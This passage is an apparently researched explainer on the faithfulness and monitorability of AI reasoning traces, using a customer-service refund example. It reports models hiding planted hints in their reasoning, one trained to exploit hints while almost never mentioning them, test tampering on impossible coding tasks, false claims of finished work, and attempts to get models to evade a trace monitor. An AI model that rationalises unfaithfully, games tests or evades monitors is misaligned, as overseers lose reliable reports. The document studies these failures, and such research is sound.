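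The researchers then recruited 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each of them 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question highlighted a later sentence and four earlier ones, one of which had influenced it. Participants also saw how the later sentence would change without the one that influenced it. They chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a difference. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer for 25 of the questions, but the popular answer was right for only 40 per cent of those (the abstract gives 42).

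In one of the test's questions, a man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a natural choice is the one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting the restatement presumably changed nothing because the model could still read the figure in the original question, while deleting the filler changed the text that followed.

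The result is strong evidence against reading a trace as a story in which each sentence leads to the next for the obvious reason, but weaker evidence against more modest uses. An administrator who finds "limit is 14" in the kettle trace wants to know whether the model applied the wrong limit, and doesn't need to know which sentence led to which. Also, when influence is measured by deletion, a fact that appears twice may seem to have none. Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces (38 per cent) than on Qwen3's (21 per cent, which is below chance).

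### Confidence in right and wrong answers

People seldom read a chatbot's reasoning to test its answer. If they read it at all, they do so while deciding whether to accept the answer, and seeing it could make them more willing to accept any answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) found that displayed "thinking" raised trust even when the text had no connection to the answer. In the experiment, 234 people brought a personal problem, such as a bad habit, to a chatbot, and some saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice. The researchers generated the panel's text with a separate prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values, and they used the same prompt for the advice in every group.

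When the panel emphasised expertise, participants gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 without a panel. One participant said the panel "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The panel was no evidence of this, because the advice did not depend on it. The researchers measured impressions, not whether anybody followed bad advice, but the result means that higher trust is not evidence that a display informs people.

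Researchers can't tell whether a display informs people unless they record reliance on right and wrong answers separately. Kim and colleagues did this in a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. The explanations were supporting details of the kind a chatbot ordinarily includes in its reply, so the finding applies most directly to reasoning summaries and to explanations that a customer requests afterwards.

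Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested raw traces directly. They gave problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who could follow the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

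| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues would predict. The raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. Summaries slightly raised acceptance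 of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of three percentage points is about three judgements, and the experiment can't rank the formats with any confidence. It does suggest that raw traces don't help people reject wrong answers, which is the main thing a user would want from them.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the raw trace as helpful in only 56.5 per cent. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent). A confusing trace may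 have been a sign that the model was struggling, in which case a good summary might remove a useful warning.

A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), reports a larger benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions on trust evaluation, or judging how far to trust another party, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by about 29 per cent and confidence by about 25 per cent. People can learn from a correct explanation, but an average over all 12 questions doesn't show what the volunteers did when an explanation was wrong.

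In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Showing a long raw trace in full might therefore raise people's confidence in an answer even if they read very little of the trace.

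### Sources and stated uncertainty

A chatbot could also show where its information came from, or how uncertain its answer is. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, clickable sources did better than explanations because they reduced reliance on incorrect answers. They also increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did. A source gives people something outside the model to compare with the answer, whereas an explanation usually comes from the same model that produced the answer.

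Sources only help if people open them and act on what they find. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool for questions about research papers that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. The study's 26 participants trusted the model less with this tool than with a simpler interface, but how much they relied on the model did not change significantly. A sample this small could miss a modest effect.

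Chatbots also mention evidence much more often than they link to it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of real conversations. When the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9 per cent of the answers referred to research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The collections don't preserve every link users were shown, so the real gap is probably smaller.

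Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these exchanges. That is more checking than the laboratory results might suggest, but the figure excludes users who read an answer and left. Also, a language model classified the exchanges, and one human coder agreed with about nine in ten of those it had labelled as checking or challenging. In conversations where people were looking for information, answers with a visible reasoning trace tended to attract objections more than requests for evidence. The traces may have given people something specific to object to, or they may have accompanied harder questions.

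Customer service chatbots rarely state their uncertainty, but experiments support doing so. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded explanations to match the model's own confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Park and colleagues found that confident wording made readers less likely to notice errors in the reasoning, even though it hardly changed how much they trusted the system. A chatbot that wrote "I may have misread the policy on faulty goods" would give the customer a reason to check. But the warning has to appear mostly when the model is likely to be wrong, and the model's confidence may stay high when it has overlooked a clause.

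Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. If the effect is real, a summary that leaves out a contradiction in the raw trace removes a warning that could keep readers from relying on a wrong answer.

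### Whether the benefit is worth the cost

Premise 5 is a comparison of these benefits with the drawbacks. Loss of privacy is the most serious drawback, and reading time is the easiest to estimate. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment needed about a minute for a solution of four to seven steps. The kettle trace has 310 tokens, or roughly 230 words, and would take about as long. That is little time to spend on one disputed refund, but a shop that refuses 5,000 refunds a month would need more than 80 hours to read the reasoning behind all of them. Its administrators would have to use the log to pick out the suspicious refusals and read only those.

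Administrators who work this way have advantages that the participants in these experiments lacked. They know the policy, can compare many conversations, and can change the instructions and run the question again. A trace that misleads a customer could still give administrators suspicions to test. This is an inference from how administrators work, since the experiments mostly had members of the public judge single answers to puzzles and quiz questions.

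The benefit of a trace also depends on what else the shop could show. The shop could give the customer the relevant clause and the delivery date in two lines. The customer could use these to object whether or not the trace is faithful, and they wouldn't reveal the shop's instruction to offer a voucher first. Adding the raw trace would help the customer little. The administrator, however, already has the clause and the date and still can't explain the refusal, so the trace may be the only new evidence available.

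## Whether the reasoning shown reflects how the answer was produced

The line "21 days since delivery, limit is 14" in the kettle trace is useful to an administrator only if it reflects why the model refused the refund. The model might have refused because of something missing from the trace, such as an instruction in the system prompt to keep refunds low, and added the 14-day limit as a more acceptable reason.

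### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. A faithful trace can still lack other qualities that readers tend to assume come with faithfulness.

Whether reasoning is faithful is separate from whether it is correct. If the model did apply a 14-day limit, the line in the kettle trace is faithful but wrong. Correct reasoning can also be unfaithful, as when a model has memorised that 17 times 6 is 102 and writes out a correct long multiplication that had no effect on its answer.

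Plausibility is how convincing the reasoning trace is to a reader. Suppose a model always picks the first job candidate on a list and then writes that the candidate has relevant experience. Most candidates have some, so the explanation sounds reasonable whoever is listed first.

The last is completeness, which is whether the trace includes everything that contributed to the answer. If the 14-day limit and the instruction to keep refunds low both contributed to the refusal, a trace that mentions only the limit is true but incomplete. Someone who read it would be surprised when the refusals continued after the shop fixed the clause. Some tests count an omission like this as unfaithful, even if every sentence in the trace is true.

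### From computation to trace to summary

A language model computes each token by running the text so far through its network, a step called a forward pass. Each pass involves a great deal of calculation, but only the chosen token becomes text. The reasoning trace a model writes as it works is therefore not guaranteed to describe how it produced the answer. Anthropic says the same of its own models, and adds that English may be unable to convey every nuance of a decision inside a network.

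Most hosted chatbots show customers a summary instead of the raw trace, which adds another way for the reasoning shown to differ from how the answer was produced. The summary can misrepresent a faithful trace, and even an accurate summary can mislead if the trace is unfaithful. Nearly all published experiments examine the model's own text, so they provide little evidence about summaries.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a reasoning trace can be unfaithful. No single test detects all three. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model has in effect already settled on an answer, and the text supplies reasons for it. In scaffolding, the model needs to generate the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the calculation they support. In steganography, the exact choice or order of words carries information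 that an ordinary reader cannot see.

### Planting a hint

Researchers most often look for post-hoc rationalisation by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before reasoning models existed. They added biasing features, such as a suggested wrong answer or a pattern in the position of the correct option. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the cause.

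The version now in common use has four steps:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with four options. When hints are added, 40 answers switch to the hinted option, and the traces for 10 of those 40 answers mention the hint. The raw faithfulness score is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The other 60 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the answer.

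Some of the 40 switches may be accidental, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. We can estimate how many from the answers that switched to an option nobody hinted at. Each question has two such options, besides the original answer and the hinted one. If 8 answers switched to those two options, about 4 to each, then about 4 of the switches to the hinted option were probably accidental too. That leaves about 36 that the hint caused, so the corrected score is 10 out of 36, or about 28 per cent.

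In general, if there are *n* options, a share *p* of the answers moves to the hinted option, and a share *q* moves to other options, then the corrected score is the raw score divided by 1 − *q*/((*n* − 2)*p*). In the example, this is 0.25 divided by 0.9. The correction assumes that accidental switches are spread evenly across the available options.

Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and that a particular answer was correct. Averaged over all types of hint, the hint appeared in Claude's traces 25 per cent of the time and in R1's 39 per cent. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, the rates were 41 per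 cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

The unfaithful traces were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Traces also tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping that if it relied more on its reasoning, it would also report more of what influenced it. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, but levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings its traces mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hint points to fish as the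 answer to a question about what raises cancer risk, and the trace contains a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

Open-weight models have since acknowledged hints at much higher rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them on 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It used Chen and colleagues' six categories of hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 41,832 runs, five text-based hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

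The share of hints acknowledged in the traces varied widely by type: 79.4 per cent for hints from an unauthorised source, 77.7 per cent for hints about what the grading software expected, 53.9 per cent for hints from a professor, and 35.5 per cent for hints telling the model that it had chosen this answer before. The last type resembles a common situation in customer service, where a chatbot often has its own previous replies in its input. It might repeat a refusal because the earlier one is there, and write a new reason each time.

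R1 scored 39 per cent in one experiment and 74.8 per cent in the other. Young suggests several reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. In another experiment, which Young cites, Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. R1's faithfulness rate clearly varies across prompts.

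### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. A trace might begin "A professor thinks the answer is C, but I should work it out", continue with some chemistry and end at C. A search for the word "professor" would count this trace as faithful, but a judge who asked whether it presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer might not count it as faithful.

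In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces. The first looked for set phrases. The second did the same, then sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The table shows the overall results and those for five of the models.

| Model | Set phrases | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
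|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first for faithfulness under the panel-based method but seventh under Claude's scoring, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Both methods scored the same traces, so these differences come entirely from the scoring.

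The methods disagreed most about the professor hint. The panel method counted 97.3 per cent of those traces as faithful, and Claude counted 53.9 per cent. In 883 cases only the panel method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Random error would not be so lopsided, so the two methods were measuring different things. One was closer to measuring whether the trace mentions the hint, and the other to measuring whether it gives the hint as a reason.

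Differences between papers are larger still, because the hints, questions and model versions change along with the scoring. Sources can also disagree about what a published figure measures. Young presents Chen and colleagues' 39 per cent as a rate for hints that appeal to agreement with the user or an expert, whereas Anthropic gives it as the average over all types of hint. A buyer who compares such percentages across papers might choose a model only because its paper used the most lenient judge. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, provided that the models rank in the same order when the scoring method changes.

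### Cutting, corrupting and removing steps

Hint tests can show that a trace leaves something out, but they can't show whether the text that is there had any effect on the answer. Researchers test this by changing the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried several changes on Claude models:

- They cut the reasoning off part of the way through and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer was already the final one, the model did not need the rest.
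- They inserted a mistake. An answer that stayed the same probably did not depend on the altered step.
- They reworded the reasoning and kept its meaning. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answers survived, the content had not been necessary.

How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

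In the kettle case, the shop could change "limit is 14" to "limit is 30" and let the model continue. If the model then approved the refund, the limit in the trace probably affected the decision. If it still refused, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have detected the change and gone back to the old figure without showing this in the trace. The shop could run this test only on an open-weight model, because it can't edit a hosted model's raw trace.

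An easier test compares a model's answer after reasoning with its answer when told not to reason. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran this test on 100 school mathematics problems. Reasoning changed the answer in 54 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta treats these percentages as faithfulness scores, but they are closer to measures of how much each model needed to reason. A model that can answer without reasoning may still show reasoning that reflects how it produced its answer.

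The figures may also be unstable. Claude's score rose from 27 to 89 per cent when Mehta sampled five attempts at each problem instead of one, although sampling more attempts shouldn't change how the model produces each one.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether a model's answer depends on individual sentences of its reasoning. They gave 16 models up to six tasks, mostly with several hundred examples each. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counted it as necessary if the answer changed. They also showed the model each sentence alone and counted it as sufficient if the model still reached the same answer. Their overall score multiplies the share of necessary sentences by the share that were not sufficient, so it is high when most sentences are necessary and few are sufficient.

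| Model | Film reviews: necessary | Film reviews: sufficient | Mathematics: necessary | Mathematics: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three groups. In genuine reasoning, the reasoning text improves accuracy and individual steps matter, as with R1-32B on mathematics. In scaffolding, the text improves accuracy but no particular step matters much. Kimi-K2.5, for example, solved 96 per cent of the mathematics problems with reasoning and 2 per cent without it, yet removing a sentence almost never changed its answer. In decoration, the text does not improve accuracy and individual steps do not matter, which is how they classify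 GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews.

"Decoration" is too strong a word for some of this reasoning, because the model may use a sentence even if removing it doesn't change the answer. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2 per cent of the time. But if a patient has three symptoms that all point to the same disease, a doctor who forgot one would still make the same diagnosis. The model can also recover a deleted fact from the question, as may have happened in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

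A further test by Basu and Chakraborty supports this reading. They wrote 100 short examples with conflicting evidence, such as a review that praised a film's story and condemned its acting. In these examples, the share of necessary sentences was 35 per cent for Claude, compared with 3 per cent when a single cue determined the answer. The share rose from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18 to 30 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The refund policy also contains competing clauses, so a sentence in the kettle trace may have more influence than the results for simple reviews suggest.

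The high scores need checking too. Each film review in this test is either positive or negative, so guessing would reproduce the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini did so only 1.6 per cent of the time when given one sentence of its reasoning. It may often have given no answer the software could recognise, in which case the test would have measured a failure to respond. OpenAI also doesn't release o4-mini's raw trace, so the sentences must have come from reasoning the model wrote in its visible output.

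Basu and Chakraborty credit the better results to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outcomes. However, the R1 models they tested have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. If these are the same models, their results are only indirect evidence that reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

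### Comparing answers to related questions

An influence on a model's answer can be impossible to see in a single exchange. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model whose answer shifts towards what the user already believes. Each reply may look coherent, and the problem appears only when someone compares replies to users with different beliefs.

Contradictory answers can reveal unfaithful reasoning even without a planted hint. Suppose a model is asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and, in a separate conversation, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If it says yes both times and supports each answer with figures, at least one set of figures can't have determined the answer. A general tendency to say yes would explain both answers, but it would appear in neither trace. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in natural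 prompts of this sort, so the problem is not limited to experiments with planted hints.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on planted hints and reasoning errors work poorly on strong models, which fall for fewer tricks and make fewer mistakes, leaving less to measure. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

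The procedure starts with a model's answer to one question, for example whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, is given that answer and a profile that differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for the new profile, once without the explanation for the original answer and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, the predictor should be more accurate with it.

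The score is the share of the possible improvement in a predictor's accuracy that the explanation produces. If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were more useful than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its behaviour that an outside observer could not guess. The main results are for explanations written for the user, but the conclusion also held for reasoning traces.

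The explanations misled all five predictors in 15.1 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

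These results are the best evidence that reading a model's account of itself is useful. Still, the explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement, although no explanation could achieve all of it if the model's answers vary by chance. An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it, just as "she never drives at night" predicts what somebody will do without giving the cause.

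A shop can use the same idea without a raw trace. It could rerun the kettle conversation with the delivery date changed to 12 days ago. If a 14-day limit caused the refusal, the chatbot should now approve the refund. If it still refuses, the shop should look for another cause.

### The objection that the hints are too easy

The results from planted hints may apply only to influences so simple that the model didn't need to write about them. In the discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one commenter argued that following an easily noticed hint takes very little unseen reasoning, which can happen within a single forward pass. A long calculation, however, requires the model to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. On this view, traces become more informative as tasks get harder. Anthropic accepts part of the objection, acknowledging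 that its questions were not difficult enough to require written reasoning.

The finding that faithfulness fell on harder questions does not refute this, because copying an answer from a hint is as easy for a graduate-level chemistry question as for any other.

The objection is strongest for long tasks such as finding a fault in a large program, where a model is unlikely to do all the work without leaving some of it in the text. In those cases, a trace may also reveal misconduct even if it isn't a full account. The objection is much weaker for customer service, where a single forward pass could be enough for a model to overlook a clause, assume that a customer broke the kettle or follow an earlier reply. The model could then write a paragraph about the 14-day limit instead. Even when a model depends on the text to reach its answer, the text may not describe how it did so, as Kimi-K2.5's results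 on mathematics illustrate.

A newer model may also be able to complete a task without writing down the intermediate results that an older model needed to. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI says the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

Outsiders have little direct evidence about faithfulness in the newest hosted models, because the providers keep the raw traces. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic said in the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithfulness. Its latest cards include scores for unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman say that the problem appears consistently in these scores, with some improvement in more powerful models. They also report that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations, and that Google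 does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. OpenAI says that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these companies publishes a set of tests that covers rationalisation, scaffolding and steganography. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to raw traces so they can check the companies' figures. Several developers have already shared raw traces under agreed terms in a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

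### What the answer and the summary leave out

Even when a trace mentions an influence, the visible answer often omits it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answers of the same 12 open-weight models separately for words related to the hint. The results below cover the 10,506 cases in which the model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
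|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, words connected with the hint appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning traces and in none of the 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 19.6 per cent of cases.

These figures show where the search words appeared, but they don't establish that the models concealed anything. The prompt told the models to select one option, so a short answer had no obvious place to mention a professor. Reasoning is also much longer than an answer, which makes a match more likely, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", also appear in ordinary reasoning. Still, a company that keeps only the answers would miss much of the available evidence about what influenced them, whereas one that could read the raw traces would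 have something to investigate in most cases.

Reasoning summaries may also leave out influences on the answer, but very few studies have directly tested whether they match the raw traces, because outside researchers rarely have both. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the two directly and found that the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary.

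The length of a summary doesn't show what it left out, because cutting four-fifths of a trace may remove only repetition, while cutting one sentence may remove the mention of a hint. The missing experiment, which would measure how often summaries drop such mentions, would be fairly simple to run on open-weight models. Researchers could take traces that acknowledge a planted hint, have a second model summarise them as it would for customers, and count how many summaries still mention the hint. The result would depend on the summarising model and its instructions, which for hosted chatbots only the provider knows in full. A provider could run the same test on its own traces and publish the rate.

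## What an incomplete trace can still reveal

A trace can leave out the reason for an answer and still show an administrator that something is wrong. Suppose the shop's chatbot refused the kettle refund because it was instructed to keep refunds low, and its trace never mentions this. The trace is unfaithful, but it contains "limit is 14", so an administrator looking for refunds on faulty goods refused under the 14-day rule would still find it.

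Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the trace can detect or predict a specified behaviour, whether or not the trace is complete. On a busy service, the reader is usually another model, called a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that monitorability depends as much on the monitor as on the trace, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a faithful trace in French. Monitorability also depends on the behaviour. The kettle trace, for example, reveals the wrong limit but not a general tendency to refuse.

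In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They wrote a prompt that lets any capable model score both, and several leading models scored well on hard benchmarks. The trace "21 days since delivery, limit is 14" would probably score well too, because anyone who accepted it would refuse the refund, but a high score doesn't establish that the text caused the answer. They add that their method measures how models write by default and can't replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

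### Why hard tasks leave more in the text

Many planted hints are so easy that a model can follow them without writing anything down. Researchers can make a hint harder, for instance by giving the position of the answer as the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Most models have to write out some of that multiplication, where a monitor can see it. Emmons and other colleagues argued in an earlier 2025 paper that this also holds for hard tasks in general, because a model can't leave out written work it needs to reach its answer.

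METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025; "CoT" means "chain of thought") tested the argument on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers because models can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same science questions twice with no hint, it corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. The researchers kept only the mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and gave the model one of 131 clues to the answer. If it then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue.

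The researchers also had each model interpret the clues without reasoning first, to find out which ones it could work out only in writing. They then judged the traces by a strict standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which required only that it show every major step of working the clue out. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This is a false account of where the numbers came from, but a reader can still see what the model did with them.

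The traces were often unfaithful under the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the model had to write out its working to use the clue, and it suspected those three might be labelling errors.

METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3, which read the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a model had used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those in which it had not. Detection averaged 99 per cent even for clues that the models could interpret without writing anything. This doesn't follow from the argument about hard tasks. One likely explanation is that a trace looks suspicious when it suddenly arrives at the answer to a very hard problem, whether or not it mentions a clue. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to get the models to hide their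 use of clues but could not defeat the detector.

The experiment was artificial in ways that probably helped the detector. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR had to instruct the models forcefully to use them. The runs without clues also used easier problems, so the detector may have responded to other differences between the two sets. METR expects monitoring to work much worse for simple behaviour, such as flattering the user or taking a job applicant's sex into account.

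Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable…*, tested 11 models from six families by repeating an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues. Every model sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, the largest excess was 5 points. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.5's raw trace, so its figure may be high partly because a summary left out mentions of the hints.

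Dhoot then measured how much each model needed written reasoning to work out different kinds of hint. Most needed it to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. A test that forces one model to show its working may therefore not force another to do so. However, the models usually mentioned the hints they followed even when they didn't need to write anything down. Dhoot suspects that they learned to do this in training, in which case different training could remove the habit.

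### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

An operator that stores tool calls and answers but no reasoning is in the position of what Guan and colleagues call an action-only monitor. They compared this kind of monitor with one that read only the reasoning and one that read everything, using three types of test:

- In some tests, they changed the prompt, for instance by adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had influenced the answer.
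- In others, they set mathematics and physics problems that could be solved only with certain known theorems, and the monitor looked for one of those theorems in the trace.
- In the rest, the outcome gave the behaviour away. If a model passed the tests for an impossible programming task, for example, it must have tampered with them.

The monitor that read only the model's actions did moderately well. The monitor that read only the reasoning did significantly better, even though it saw neither the tool calls nor the final answer, and the monitor that read everything generally did best. In one impossible programming task, the model described its approach in the trace as "arguably cheating", which is easier to spot than the trick itself in a long program.

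The advantage depends on what the monitor is looking for. Wang, Pei and colleagues' program caught all 72 planted workflow faults without reading any reasoning, because a skipped policy check is visible in the list of actions. Guan and colleagues found that monitoring could fail when a model's tools had stopped working and it falsely claimed to have finished the task. A lie like this takes no planning, so the trace may contain no sign of it. If the shop's chatbot told a customer that a refund was on its way after the payment software returned an error, a simple rule comparing the reply with the error code would work better than a monitor reading the trace.

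Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. An operator can sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar performance with better monitoring, although this takes more computation in total. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning behind its answers also helped in many of the tests.

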